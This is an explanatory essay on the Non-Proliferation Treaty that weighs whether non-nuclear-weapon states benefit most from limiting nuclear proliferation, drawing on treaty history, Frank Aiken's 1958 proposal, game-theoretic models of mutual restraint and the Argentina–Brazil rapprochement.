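# Whether non-nuclear-weapon states gain most from limiting nuclear proliferation

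## The treaty, its two classes of state, and what "gaining most" means

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970, and nearly every state has joined. Its members fall into two classes. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons, and all the others have promised not to acquire any.

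That looks like a bad deal for the states without the bomb, and many of them have complained about it since the 1960s. Defenders of the treaty reply that these states gain most, because the treaty keeps the bomb away from their neighbours. Some critics answer that the great powers gain most, since they keep a near-monopoly. A smaller group doubts that limiting the number of nuclear-armed states makes the world safer.

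### What the treaty forbids, and to whom

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles. The first three contain its main rules against the spread of nuclear weapons.

Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping or encouraging a non-nuclear-weapon state (a "non-nuclear state" for short) to make or acquire them. Under Article II, each non-nuclear state promises not to receive or make such weapons, or seek help in making them. The ban also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", so a government cannot justify building a bomb by saying it is for digging canals. Article III requires non-nuclear states, but not the five nuclear-weapon states, to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International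 Atomic Energy Agency, on all the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities.

Nothing in these articles stops the five from keeping, modernising or enlarging their arsenals. Article VI obliges every party to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament but sets no deadline, and Article IV protects the right to civilian nuclear energy. In *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), Liviu Horovitz and Jonas Schneider of SWP, a Berlin research institute, regard those two clauses as a diplomatic superstructure on top of a "strategic core", which is that non-nuclear states forgo the bomb because they expect their peers to do the same.

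Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it first tested a little over two years before the cutoff, but India did not test until 1974. Changing the date would require an amendment approved by a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states. A state that builds a bomb today therefore does not become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty; it is either outside the treaty or in breach of it. South Africa gave up its weapons and joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state in 1991.

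The treaty is usually said to have 191 parties, of which five are nuclear-weapon states and 186 are non-nuclear-weapon states. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, notes that the 191 include the Holy See, Palestine and North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it had left. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, counts 185 non-nuclear states, which is the figure without North Korea. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan are the only members of the United Nations that never joined, and all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons. Those three and North Korea, which is outside the treaty in practice, bring the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute, puts their combined inventory at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with Russia and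 the United States holding about 83 per cent of the usable ones.

Article X lets a party withdraw from the treaty if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, provided that it gives the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and states its reasons. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 but suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared that it would be out the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* reports no definitive legal opinion on whether this withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. Kutchesfahani (2018), in *The NPT at 50*, points out that Article X sets no consequences for a state that withdraws and then builds nuclear weapons.

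The treaty's exit clause lets a non-nuclear state take back its promise, so the state gives up less than it seems to, but it also receives less because its neighbours can withdraw too.

### The charge of unfairness

In 1968 Argentina's ambassador to the United Nations, José María Ruda, called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed". France stayed out until 1992. Its foreign minister had objected in 1967, in remarks quoted by New Left Review, that the draft restrained countries that mostly could not build the bomb anyway while it strengthened "the monopolies of the great powers". During the negotiations, non-nuclear states asked for guarantees of protection against nuclear attack but did not get them, as Kutchesfahani recounts. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998), an adviser to India's prime minister, defended India's tests and asked why deterrence should work for the West and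 not for India. In *Nuclear Injustice in New York*, Kulacki (2026) asks how much longer the non-nuclear states should have to wait for the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm.

One answer to this charge is that the five owe the other states civilian technology and, some day, disarmament in return. The claim that non-nuclear states gain most is a different answer. If it is right, these states would have good reason to want the treaty even if the five gave them nothing. FAS's *Fighting Proliferation* argues roughly this. It treats a lower risk of accidental nuclear war, and of "catalytic" war (one that a third party sets off between others), as worth having for states with and without the bomb, so nothing more is needed in return. The treaty would still be unfair, but an unequal rule can leave even those it treats worse better off than they would be with no rule. Whether this treaty does so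 depends on its consequences.

### A good that everyone shares, unequally

A public good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* defines it, is non-rivalrous and non-excludable, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from using it. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* counts the prevention of nuclear proliferation among the *global* public goods, along with the prevention of pandemics and climate change. It fits the definition fairly well. When Brazil does not build a bomb, Argentina's gain in security does not reduce Uruguay's, and even India, Pakistan and Israel benefit from the restraint of the 186 without having joined them. This also suggests why restraint is hard to sustain, since a state can try to benefit from other states' restraint while abandoning its own.

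Everyone can gain from non-proliferation without gaining the same amount. *Why Cooperate?* (Whiteside 2009), a review of Barrett's book, uses the example of a lighthouse, whose light reaches all ships. But a ship that passes close to the rocks every night benefits far more than one that sails by once a year, and a town far inland benefits only through slightly cheaper fish. The benefits of nuclear restraint are also uneven, perhaps more so, because many of them are local. Brazil's restraint, for example, matters a great deal to Argentina but rather little to Finland. Both sides could therefore agree that everyone gains from non-proliferation and still disagree about who gains *most*.

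### Three ways to measure a gain, and one guess behind them all

If the benefit is a lower chance of a nuclear attack, it can be measured in expected deaths avoided (the drop in the chance of an attack multiplied by the number of people it would kill). The numbers below are invented and are meant only to show that the ranking depends on the measure.

| | Large nuclear-weapon state | Small non-nuclear state |
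|---|---|---|
| Population | 300 million | 5 million |
| Deaths if an attack comes | 10 million | 1 million |
| Chance of attack without limits | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of attack with limits | 9% | 1% |
| Expected deaths avoided | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Same, as a share of population | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 125 |
| Share of the danger removed | one tenth | four fifths |

The large state gains most in absolute terms, but the small one gains about 24 times as much relative to population, and the danger it started with also falls by a far larger proportion. People who say that non-nuclear states gain most probably mean one of these relative measures, while those who say that great powers do may well mean the absolute one, so both could be right.

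The third measure subtracts what a state gives up. The large state keeps its arsenal, so its net gain is close to its gross gain, but the small state gives up a deterrent of its own. The 5 per cent in the table assumes that the small state stays unarmed while others arm. If its own bomb could have cut that danger to 2 per cent, the limits reduce it only from 2 per cent to 1, and the gain shrinks from 40,000 expected deaths avoided to 10,000. If its own bomb would have cut the danger to zero, the limits leave it worse off. A full account would also subtract the burden of inspections and add the money the state saved by not building an arsenal.

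If most non-nuclear states could never have built a bomb, the French minister was right that the treaty restricted states that were already restricted. But those states also gave up almost nothing by accepting it, so whatever safety it brought them was almost all gain.

The word "states" is also ambiguous. The claim might be about the 186 non-nuclear-weapon states as a group, the typical one, or the single state that gains most. Small gains to each of the 186 can add up to more than the large gains of the five nuclear-weapon states, even if none of the 186 gains as much as the United States.

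Each of these measures depends on a guess about what would have happened without limits on proliferation, which nobody has observed. The guess depends partly on which limits are removed. Removing only the treaty would leave export controls and American promises of protection in place, and according to SWP, those promises have for half a century weakened other states' reasons to seek the bomb. Against that baseline, the treaty itself may have added only modestly to everyone's safety. Removing every limit gives a much larger but much less certain gain. The gain also depends on which states would have armed. If Brazil would never have built a bomb, its signature did not protect Argentina, though it may have offered something nearly as useful, a reason to believe that no bomb was coming. American forecasts in the 1960s offered an alarming baseline, but they turned out badly wrong.

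### Four kinds of non-nuclear state

The small state in the table is a composite, and real non-nuclear states differ from one another at least as much as they differ from the five nuclear-weapon states. They fall into four groups, based mainly on whom they fear and who protects them. Some states could fit two groups. South Korea, for example, faces a nuclear-armed neighbour and has an American promise of defence. The simplest rule is to count a state with a security guarantee (a promise by a nuclear-armed state to defend it) as an ally for as long as the guarantee seems credible.

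States with a non-nuclear regional rival are the ones that the treaty's defenders usually have in mind. Saudi Arabia is a current example. Its rival Iran is a party to the treaty without nuclear weapons, and Saudi Arabia's own nuclear choices depend heavily on what Iran does, according to SWP. Here the trade is direct, one neighbour's restraint for another's, and the gain can be very large. It can also vanish. Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). (Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with nuclear-armed Pakistan in 2025, but whether that amounts to a nuclear guarantee is unclear.)

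For a state whose rival already has the bomb, the neighbour argument mostly fails, because the treaty does not take that bomb away. Ukraine handed the Soviet weapons on its territory to Russia, joined as a non-nuclear state and received a Russian pledge in 1994 to respect its borders; Russia later invaded. Such a state still benefits if no other enemy acquires the bomb, but it could easily lose more than it gains from the treaty. India saw itself in this position in 1968, six years after a war with China and four years after China's first test, and refused to sign. Iran is in this position too, since Israel and the United States, which attacked it in 2026, are both nuclear-armed. Iran's promise not to build nuclear weapons therefore benefits Saudi Arabia but quite possibly leaves Iran worse off.

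Allies protected by a nuclear guarantee have a substitute for their own bomb. Japan relies on American nuclear forces to deter China, Russia and North Korea, and its uranium-enrichment and reprocessing plants would let it build a weapon sooner if it ever wanted one. By forgoing nuclear weapons, it gives up comparatively little while the guarantee is credible, but a great deal if the guarantee fails. The arrangement also makes Japan dependent on the United States, and SWP lists influence over non-nuclear allies among the benefits nuclear powers get from non-proliferation. These allies are now the states debating most openly whether to build a bomb, although others criticize the treaty's unfairness more loudly.

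The last group is the states with no serious rival. Ghana, for example, has no neighbour likely to build a nuclear weapon and had no weapons programme to abandon. It gives up almost nothing, and it gains a smaller chance of a distant nuclear war that would disrupt its trade and food supply. Its net gain is almost certainly positive but probably small compared with Saudi Arabia's. This may well be the largest of the four groups. Kutchesfahani counts about 115 countries in nuclear-weapon-free zones, regions whose members have banned the weapons by separate treaties, and only a few of those countries have serious rivals. The neighbour argument could therefore be true of the states that face the most danger but not of the typical member of the 186.

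## The case that non-nuclear states gain most

The NPT's ban on spreading nuclear weapons began as a proposal from Ireland, a small, neutral, non-nuclear state, and the United States at first opposed it. The treaty's defenders can cite this history against critics, who often describe the ban as something the great powers devised for themselves. Ireland also gave most of the reasons that defenders still use.

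### Ireland's proposal

In September 1958, Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, addressed the United Nations General Assembly. He accepted that the great powers would not disarm soon and asked that nobody else get the bomb in the meantime (Aiken, 1958, *Address by Mr. Frank Aiken to the United Nations General Assembly*). In October he put a draft resolution to the First Committee, where the General Assembly debates disarmament. It would only have set up a commission to study the danger of nuclear weapons spreading, but the State Department still called it "potentially dangerous", according to the National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. The United States was stationing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies at the time and had not ruled out giving those allies control of them in a war.

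The committee adopted one paragraph, on the danger of further spread, by 37 votes to none with 44 abstentions. Aiken told the Irish parliament that he then withdrew the resolution (Oireachtas record, *Nuclear Disarmament*, 1959). He tried again each year, and O'Driscoll (2024), in *The Aiken factor*, counts three successful resolutions, in 1959, 1960 and 1961. In the Irish draft of the 1961 resolution, published by the Wilson Center, nuclear powers would promise not to give the weapons away, and other states would promise not to accept or make them. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by acclamation, which let the Irish avoid French objections.

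Aiken (1958) gave his reasons most fully that October, in *Press Release containing a Speech by Minister of External Affairs Frank Aiken*. He argued that the existing nuclear powers had strong reasons to hold back because they had great cities to lose and enemies who could retaliate. But the technology would get simpler and cheaper, and the weapons would reach states with much less to lose. In several regions, only "a kind of truce or deadlock" kept bitter enemies apart. The first of them to get a bomb would have "a temporary but enormous advantage" and would be sorely tempted to use it before its rival caught up. The stalemate that protected Washington and Moscow would not protect a small state whose enemy had the bomb when it did not.

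Aiken made the point more sharply in 1962. Henry Sokolski, in *What Does the History of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Tell Us about Its Future?*, a chapter of *Fighting Proliferation*, quotes him as comparing the sudden appearance of nuclear missiles in a new country to "pushing a gun through a neighbor's window". Aiken said neighbours might treat it as an act of war because they lacked the great powers' second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a surprise attack and still retaliate. He added that someone might be able to remove the threat by "limited measures", presumably an early attack on the new weapons. As Sokolski prints the sentence, it seems to refer to the great powers, though Aiken may have meant the neighbours. The neighbours are worse off than the great powers on either reading, because either the great powers have an option that the neighbours lack, or the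 new bomb makes a war involving the neighbours more likely before anyone has used it.

Aiken came close to claiming that non-nuclear states gain most, but he never quite did. In September 1958 he told the General Assembly that a closed nuclear club was in the interests of its members "as well as in all our interests". One of his favourite examples was a small and desperate country using a single obsolete bomb in a local quarrel, which he thought could set off a world war between the nuclear powers. The United States and the Soviet Union would have been the main targets in that war, so if this was the chief danger, they stood to gain at least as much as anyone from preventing it.

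Aiken also answered the charge of unfairness. He called the restraint voluntary, like the promises in any other treaty, and denied that a country would lose prestige by accepting it, since the world would admire a state that could build the bomb and chose not to. In his September speech, he conceded that the larger non-nuclear powers would be making "a much greater sacrifice" than small states. Ireland itself was giving up very little. The neighbour argument also fit Ireland poorly, because its nearest neighbour, Britain, already had the bomb and would keep it.

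### What the sponsors told non-nuclear states in 1968

By the mid-1960s many non-nuclear states had gone from talking about non-proliferation as a good in itself to talking about what they should get in return for it. Sokolski traces this change through the UN debates. India's representative argued in 1966 that the dangers of further spread "pale into the background" beside the arms race between the existing nuclear powers. Egypt's representative wanted the treaty to specify what those powers would do with their arsenals.

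Governments sometimes asked for something closer to Aiken's position. In 1962 the UN secretary-general asked them under what conditions they might promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and 62 replied. Most wanted particular neighbours, or all the states in their region, to make the same promise. Others, such as Italy, wanted the nuclear powers to stop building up. These were official positions, and governments do not always reveal what they would accept. Still, this is probably the best early evidence for the defenders' view, because so many states made their own restraint conditional on their neighbours' restraint.

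The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the draft treaty together and then had to persuade other states to accept it. Johnson (1967), in his *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, said that the issue was no longer whether some nations had the bomb and others did not, but whether nations would agree "to prevent a bad situation from becoming worse". His UN ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, made the same argument to the First Committee in May 1968. The Press' *Fears Of States Without Bomb* (1968) reported that Goldberg told governments to ask whether the treaty made them more secure than before, not whether it gave them perfect security. Both men compared the treaty with a world in which more and more states had nuclear weapons, and by that comparison it looks good for almost everyone. It looks less good when compared with a world in which the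 five nuclear states also disarmed.

The Soviet Union made a similar case. In March 1968 Moscow told its ambassadors in more than fifty capitals to read a statement aloud to the head of government or the foreign minister. The text, which the Wilson Center published as *Memo to Soviet Ambassadors to Notify Heads of State* (1968), predicted that nuclear weapons would spread in a kind of chain reaction unless governments stopped it. Moscow argued that any local conflict could then become a nuclear war, and that the new arms race would draw in dozens of countries and use up money they needed for their people's welfare. The memo also claimed that the treaty met the security interests of all countries.

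American officials went further in private. That same month Romania's deputy foreign minister, Macovescu, came to Washington to complain, among other things, that the draft imposed inspections only on non-nuclear states. According to a once-secret official history released by the U.S. Department of State, the American negotiators replied that inspecting the Soviet Union would add nothing to Romania's security, and that what mattered was inspection of the other non-nuclear states. On this view, the arrangement Macovescu complained about served Romania, because the inspections covered exactly those states whose restraint it would want to check. George Bunn, one of the officials, added that the treaty would make non-nuclear countries safer even if the nuclear powers gave them no assurances at all. Macovescu was unmoved. The Americans were offering protection against future nuclear powers, but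 he was worried about the existing ones, and he asked for a promise that the United States would not attack Romania if Romania did not attack it.

Non-nuclear states made the case too. The United Nations' *First Committee, 1576th Meeting* records a speech on 29 May by Fakhreddine, the delegate of Sudan, which was one of the 29 sponsors of the resolution commending the treaty. He would have liked limits on the nuclear powers' arsenals and a promise never to use them against non-nuclear states. The draft contained neither, but he supported it because he expected the number of countries able to build the bomb to keep rising. Seven could do so fairly soon, he said, and 36 others had reactors. Few of these could sustain a weapons programme, but many might try "even at the risk of overburdening their economy", and each decision to build would provoke others. He also described how a state might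 develop its bomb under cover of peaceful research and then strike a neighbour that had none.

When the General Assembly voted on the treaty that June, only four states were opposed, according to the IAEA, but 21 abstained, including India, Brazil and Argentina. Some states may have voted yes for reasons that had little to do with nuclear weapons, so a yes vote did not necessarily mean agreement with Fakhreddine. A French diplomatic report, also published by the Wilson Center, describes intense Soviet and American pressure on delegations and calls the concessions they received "more apparent than real". The most important resistance had little to do with nuclear weapons. It came from Black African states, which wanted American concessions over South Africa's rule in what is now Namibia.

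### Nye on Ukraine, and SWP's "strategic core"

Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, defended the treaty in a 1985 *Foreign Policy* article, "NPT: The Logic of Inequality". After Russia invaded Ukraine, Nye (2022) argued that in the long term all countries would benefit more from a strong non-proliferation regime than from having their own arsenals. He thought it too simple to conclude, as many people had, that Ukraine should not have given up the Soviet warheads on its territory.

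Nye compares a world in which states generally forgo nuclear weapons with one in which they generally acquire them. A government might prefer a third outcome, in which it alone has the bomb and its neighbours still hold back. He would presumably answer that this arrangement would not last, because the neighbours would respond. Whether they would is the collective-action problem at the centre of the subject. Nye's claim is also about benefits "in the long term". A strong non-proliferation regime may be better for Ukraine over fifty years, but a country facing invasion cannot wait that long.

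Horovitz and Schneider make the most explicit recent version of the argument. They argue that the treaty's strategic core is an exchange among the non-nuclear states, meant to leave none of them at a major security disadvantage. In their account, the five nuclear-weapon states and the inspectors support that exchange, and negotiators added the surrounding diplomatic arrangements during the talks.

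Diplomats argue over the superstructure at the treaty's review conferences, but SWP considers the core more important for everyday defence policy. The 2026 review conference failed, as the previous two had, this time because the United States insisted on a passage about Iran's nuclear programme and Iran refused to be singled out. Yet the delegations praised the treaty in their closing statements, and most had been ready to sign a text with very little substance to avoid another failure. Horovitz and Schneider conclude that essentially all governments want to limit the number of nuclear-armed states, despite their other disagreements.

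The treaty's long survival is a good argument that non-nuclear states benefit from limiting proliferation. If they had accepted restraint mainly in exchange for disarmament, we would expect many of them to have left after 56 years without it. Only North Korea has announced that it was leaving. The others are presumably getting something else, and their neighbours' restraint is an obvious candidate. But a state that never wanted the bomb gives up almost nothing by staying, and leaving could bring sanctions or even an attack. The treaty could therefore have survived even if its members benefit only a little. Praise in a closing speech is also weak evidence, because it is easy to give. Horovitz and Schneider list advantages for the nuclear powers too, and they do not say which group gains more.

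### The argument step by step

Aiken, the sponsors and Nye mostly claimed that *everyone* gains. Their reasons support the stronger claim, that non-nuclear states gain most, once someone puts them in order:

1. A new nuclear arsenal most threatens the states within its reach, which at first are mainly its neighbours.
2. Small states cannot afford a second-strike capability, or the radars and satellites that give warning of a missile attack.
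3. A regional arms race costs small states a larger share of their income than it would cost a great power.
4. A great power can deter a small new arsenal with the forces it already has, but the new nuclear state's neighbours cannot.
5. Therefore a non-nuclear state that holds back, on condition that its neighbours do too, is not doing the nuclear-weapon states a favour. It is looking after itself.

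The first four premises are empirical, and any of them could be wrong. The first seems to follow from geography, because a new nuclear state usually starts with aircraft or short-range missiles and is more likely to have a border dispute with a neighbour than with a distant country. An exception is a state that builds the bomb to deter a distant great power from attacking it. This premise can be tested by examining whom new nuclear states have threatened and whether their neighbours became less safe.

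On the second, France's experience is discouraging. Sokolski notes that it spent billions of dollars a year on several generations of nuclear forces, yet its NATO allies never found them credible or survivable enough. A much poorer country would do worse. Warning systems would help it less than they help the United States, because a missile from a neighboring country would arrive within minutes. But a state too poor to build a survivable force may be too poor to build any bomb. Tunisia's president told the UN in 1967 that his country would never be able to afford one. If he was right, Tunisia's signature on the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not protect anybody. Some strategists also hold that a few bombs aimed at an enemy's main cities are enough to deter an attack, a view Sokolski calls finite deterrence. If that is right, small states can protect themselves for much less money than the premise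 assumes.

The third premise is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a small survivable force costs $5 billion a year (an invented figure). That is 5 per cent of income for a country that produces $100 billion a year, but 0.02 per cent for one that produces $25 trillion. It is less certain that the arms race would happen at all. Fakhreddine and the Soviet government both assumed that one state's acquiring the bomb would lead another to do the same. If that rarely happens, limiting proliferation saves even a poor country little.

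Whether non-nuclear states gain "most" depends mainly on the fourth premise combined with the first, because their effects multiply. If a neighbour is five times as likely as a distant great power to be the target of a new arsenal, and four times as likely to fail to deter an attack, its risk is twenty times as high. These figures are again invented, but they show how two fairly ordinary differences could produce a very unequal gain. The result could reverse if the owner built its arsenal mainly to keep the great power out, since the great power could then be the more likely target. And a great power that can deter an attack on its own cities may still lose something it values, such as the freedom to send its army into the region.

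Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. They show that a neighbour's restraint is valuable, but not that a state's own restraint secures it. India would have benefited greatly if Pakistan had not built a bomb, but that gave India a reason to hold back only if its own restraint would have influenced Pakistan's decision. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, which its defenders rarely state: that neighbours hold back because others do, and that the treaty helps each of them believe that the others are doing so. This is the hardest premise to test, because it depends on what states would have done without the treaty.

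### What would follow about unfairness

If the premises hold, the treaty's unequal rules help non-nuclear states most, because without the treaty those states would be in more danger and less able to do anything about it. Ruda, in complaining about "the disarmament of the disarmed", would then have overlooked that the disarmed states also had the most to fear from one another.

Even if non-nuclear states gain most from the treaty, its inequality could still be unjust, because the comparison so far has been with no treaty at all. Suppose that, on some scale of safety, the treaty is worth 5 points to a typical non-nuclear state and 2 to the United States, so that non-nuclear states gain most. A different treaty that also required the five nuclear-weapon states to cut their arsenals might have been worth 8 points to the non-nuclear state and 1 to the United States. Non-nuclear states could reasonably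 object that they got the worse of the two treaties, even though they prefer it to nothing.

The argument also gives the five nuclear-weapon states no reason to keep their weapons for ever. The first three premises are about new arsenals and small budgets, and they would still be true if every existing warhead disappeared. Aiken wanted his ban to last only until the "total abolition of nuclear weapons renders it superfluous". Fakhreddine warned that without serious disarmament the nuclear powers would almost certainly have to accept new nuclear-armed states.

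Since the 1960s some non-nuclear states have hinted that they might arm if the five nuclear-weapon states do not disarm. Sokolski points out that this threat conflicts with the belief that more nuclear states mean more danger, since a state that holds the belief is threatening to do something it thinks would make everyone less safe. If non-nuclear states gain most from the treaty, they also have the most to lose by wrecking it. That makes their threat less believable, and the five can put off disarmament knowing that the others will probably stay.

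## Nuclear restraint as a collective-action problem among regional rivals

The defenders' argument requires that neighbours hold back because others do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to work out when they would. In this example, two rivals, A and B, both lack the bomb. Each decides once whether to arm or abstain, without knowing the other's decision. The invented scores below show how well each outcome suits a government.

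### When both rivals are tempted to arm

If both states abstain, each scores 3. If both arm, each scores 1, because each has paid for an arsenal and is in more danger than before. A state that arms alone scores 4 because it gains the head start that Aiken feared, and its neighbour scores 0. A's score comes first in each cell.

| | B abstains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

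If A expects B to abstain, it gets 3 by abstaining and 4 by arming, so it arms. If A expects B to arm, it gets 0 by abstaining and 1 by arming, so it still arms. B faces the same payoffs, so both arm and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had abstained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each has a reason not to. Exchanging promises does not help, because each side does best by breaking its promise while the other keeps its own.

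A penalty can help. Suppose that other countries impose a cost of *p* on a state that arms while its rival abstains, perhaps through sanctions or by cutting off reactor fuel. Arming alone then yields 4 − *p*, which is less than 3 whenever *p* is greater than 1. The penalty does not have to cancel the whole value of the bomb. It only has to outweigh the one point that separates arming alone from mutual restraint. (In practice the superpowers have done much of the punishing, for reasons of their own.)

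But the penalty doesn't change the incentive for a state that expects its rival to arm, which still gets 1 by arming and 0 by abstaining. Outsiders could punish that state for arming in response, but they would then be forcing it to stay defenceless.

### When both rivals need reassurance

With a penalty of 2, arming alone yields 2 instead of 4:

| | B abstains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
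| A arms | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The same scores could arise without any penalty if a government thinks that its own bomb would bring mostly expense and hostility. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to abstain if it is confident that the other will, and to arm if it is not.

A abstains if it thinks B is more likely than not to abstain. To see why, let *q* be the probability A assigns to B abstaining. If A abstains, it scores 3 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3*q*. If A arms, it scores 2 with probability *q* and 1 otherwise, for an average of 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Abstaining is better when 3*q* > 1 + *q*, which means *q* > ½.

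By the same calculation, abstaining is worthwhile under a penalty of size *p* when *q* > 1/*p*. Confidence must exceed 25 per cent if the penalty is 4 and 80 per cent if it is 1.25, so punishment and trust can partly replace each other.

The threshold also depends on how bad it would be to abstain alone. If that outcome scored −4 rather than 0, because A's government expected its neighbour to destroy the country, A would abstain only if *q* were above five sixths. The states that most fear an armed neighbour are therefore the hardest to reassure, even though they may have the most to gain from mutual restraint.

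It is hard to tell from what governments say whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Most of those that answered the UN secretary-general in 1962 wanted their neighbours to join them in promising to forgo nuclear weapons. That is consistent with an assurance game, but a government in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same and then break its promise.

### What safeguards add

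*Nonproliferation's Contribution* (Perkovich and Choubey, 2010) describes the NPT as working through assurance: as more states join, each should become more confident that its neighbours are not building a bomb. A signature alone is weak evidence, though, because a government that planned to cheat would probably sign too. Inspections are better evidence because they can detect cheating.

Suppose A puts the chance that B is abstaining at only 40 per cent, which is too low for A to abstain. Inspectors with an even chance of detecting a secret programme then visit B and find nothing. Out of 100 such visits, B would be abstaining in 40 and arming in 60, and the inspectors would miss the programme in 30 of those 60. A should therefore now put the chance that B is abstaining at 40 out of 70, or 57 per cent, which is high enough for A to abstain. If the inspectors could detect only a quarter of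 secret programmes, the figure would be 40 out of 85, or 47 per cent, and A would still arm.

So inspectors can be far from perfect and still change the outcome, provided the rivals do not start out too suspicious. If A's initial suspicion had been 10 per cent, the inspectors would have needed to catch about nine secret programmes in ten. Real inspectors have missed important ones. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra, 2018) notes that South Africa built a nuclear device without detection by the international inspectors working there, although it was then outside the NPT, so they covered only some of its sites. Iraq, a party to the treaty, was pursuing a bomb at the time of the 1990–91 Gulf War. In response, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that helps it assess a state's whole nuclear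 programme. *A World Without the NPT Redux* (Pilat, 2020) calls the protocol central to the agency's newer approach, but states do not have to accept it.

Inspections can also make cheating less rewarding. If inspectors discover a programme early enough, the neighbour can catch up, and both end up with 1. If this happens two times in three, arming in secret in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 4 one time in three and 1 otherwise. The average is 2, the same as in the assurance game, without any punishment. The state that held back also averages more than 0, because it usually has time to respond. This lowers the confidence each side needs in the other's restraint from one half to one quarter.

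The treaty therefore changes the outcome only for rivals who would have too little confidence in each other's restraint without it but have enough with it. Ghana's neighbours hardly needed convincing, while some rivals distrust each other so much that no plausible inspection would reassure them.

### Three or more rivals, and the Treaty of Tlatelolco

A state with several rivals will hold back only if it is confident enough that all of them will too. Suppose that one armed neighbour is as bad as several and that each rival decides independently. In the assurance game, the chance that every rival holds back must then be above one half. A must therefore be about 71 per cent confident in each rival if it has two, 87 per cent if it has five and 93 per cent if it has nine. If one rival has openly refused to hold back, the chance that all will do so is zero, and every state in the model arms.

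Real regions are less fragile, because not every state fears every other. But one holdout can still make states it does not threaten less secure. If B arms against the holdout, C may arm against B. This is roughly what happened when India cited China as a reason for arming, and Pakistan then armed against India.

The independence assumption is also too strict. If neighbours tend to make the same choice, A needs less confidence in each, and a treaty can align their choices by binding no state until all have joined. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, used this approach. Under Article 28, the treaty would by default come into force only after every state in the region had ratified it and accepted inspections, and outside powers had joined two protocols. One protocol applied the ban to their territories in the region, and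 the other committed the nuclear-weapon states not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members.

These conditions protected each state from being the only one to accept limits. They also let any single state stop the treaty from taking effect, so Article 28 allowed a government to waive the conditions and be bound at once, as most did. But according to Goldemberg and colleagues, by the early 1990s Argentina had not ratified the treaty, and Brazil and Chile had not waived the conditions. For more than twenty years, the treaty therefore did not bind Argentina or Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes.

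### Argentina and Brazil

Dunlap (2022), in *ABACC to the future*, calls Argentina and Brazil "rivals rather than mortal enemies". They competed for prestige and, in the 1970s, quarrelled over two hydroelectric dams on the Paraná River. Both refused to join the NPT, which they considered discriminatory. In 1974 Brazil's foreign minister recommended nuclear cooperation with Argentina, but President Geisel wrote on the memorandum that cooperation would have to wait until the two countries had settled the dam dispute and other matters. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), an archival history of the two countries' nuclear relations, quotes the note.

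Argentina and Brazil expanded their nuclear programmes at the same time. Argentina built reactors that ran on natural uranium. Brazil agreed in 1975 to buy eight reactors from West Germany, along with the technology to make their fuel. By the early 1980s both countries were also secretly developing uranium enrichment, Argentina at Pilcaniyeu and Brazil at Iperó. Enrichment can produce fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. Brazil's armed forces also prepared a nuclear test site at Cachimbo, in the Amazon. In 1985 a Brazilian newspaper reported that a former military minister had predicted the country would have its first bomb in 1990.

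By then relations had begun to improve. Argentina and Brazil settled the dam dispute in 1979, in an agreement that included Paraguay, and their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement the next year. Brazil unofficially helped Argentina when it fought Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Afterwards both armed forces worried more about powers outside the continent and less about each other. Civilian governments took over in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985.

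Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, proposed a system of mutual inspections in 1985. That November he and Brazil's president, José Sarney, signed a joint declaration on nuclear policy at Iguaçu, and issued further declarations over the next three years. Sarney visited the Pilcaniyeu plant in 1987, and Alfonsín visited Iperó in 1988. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, an oral history, describes the two presidents' decision to trust each other as "a leap of faith". Both governments still wanted to keep the option of "peaceful" nuclear explosions and still had plants that international inspectors could not enter.

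The presidential visits were useful evidence because a government that planned to race ahead in secret would have had good reason not to show its rival the plant. They were no substitute for inspections, since a president on a tour cannot measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium.

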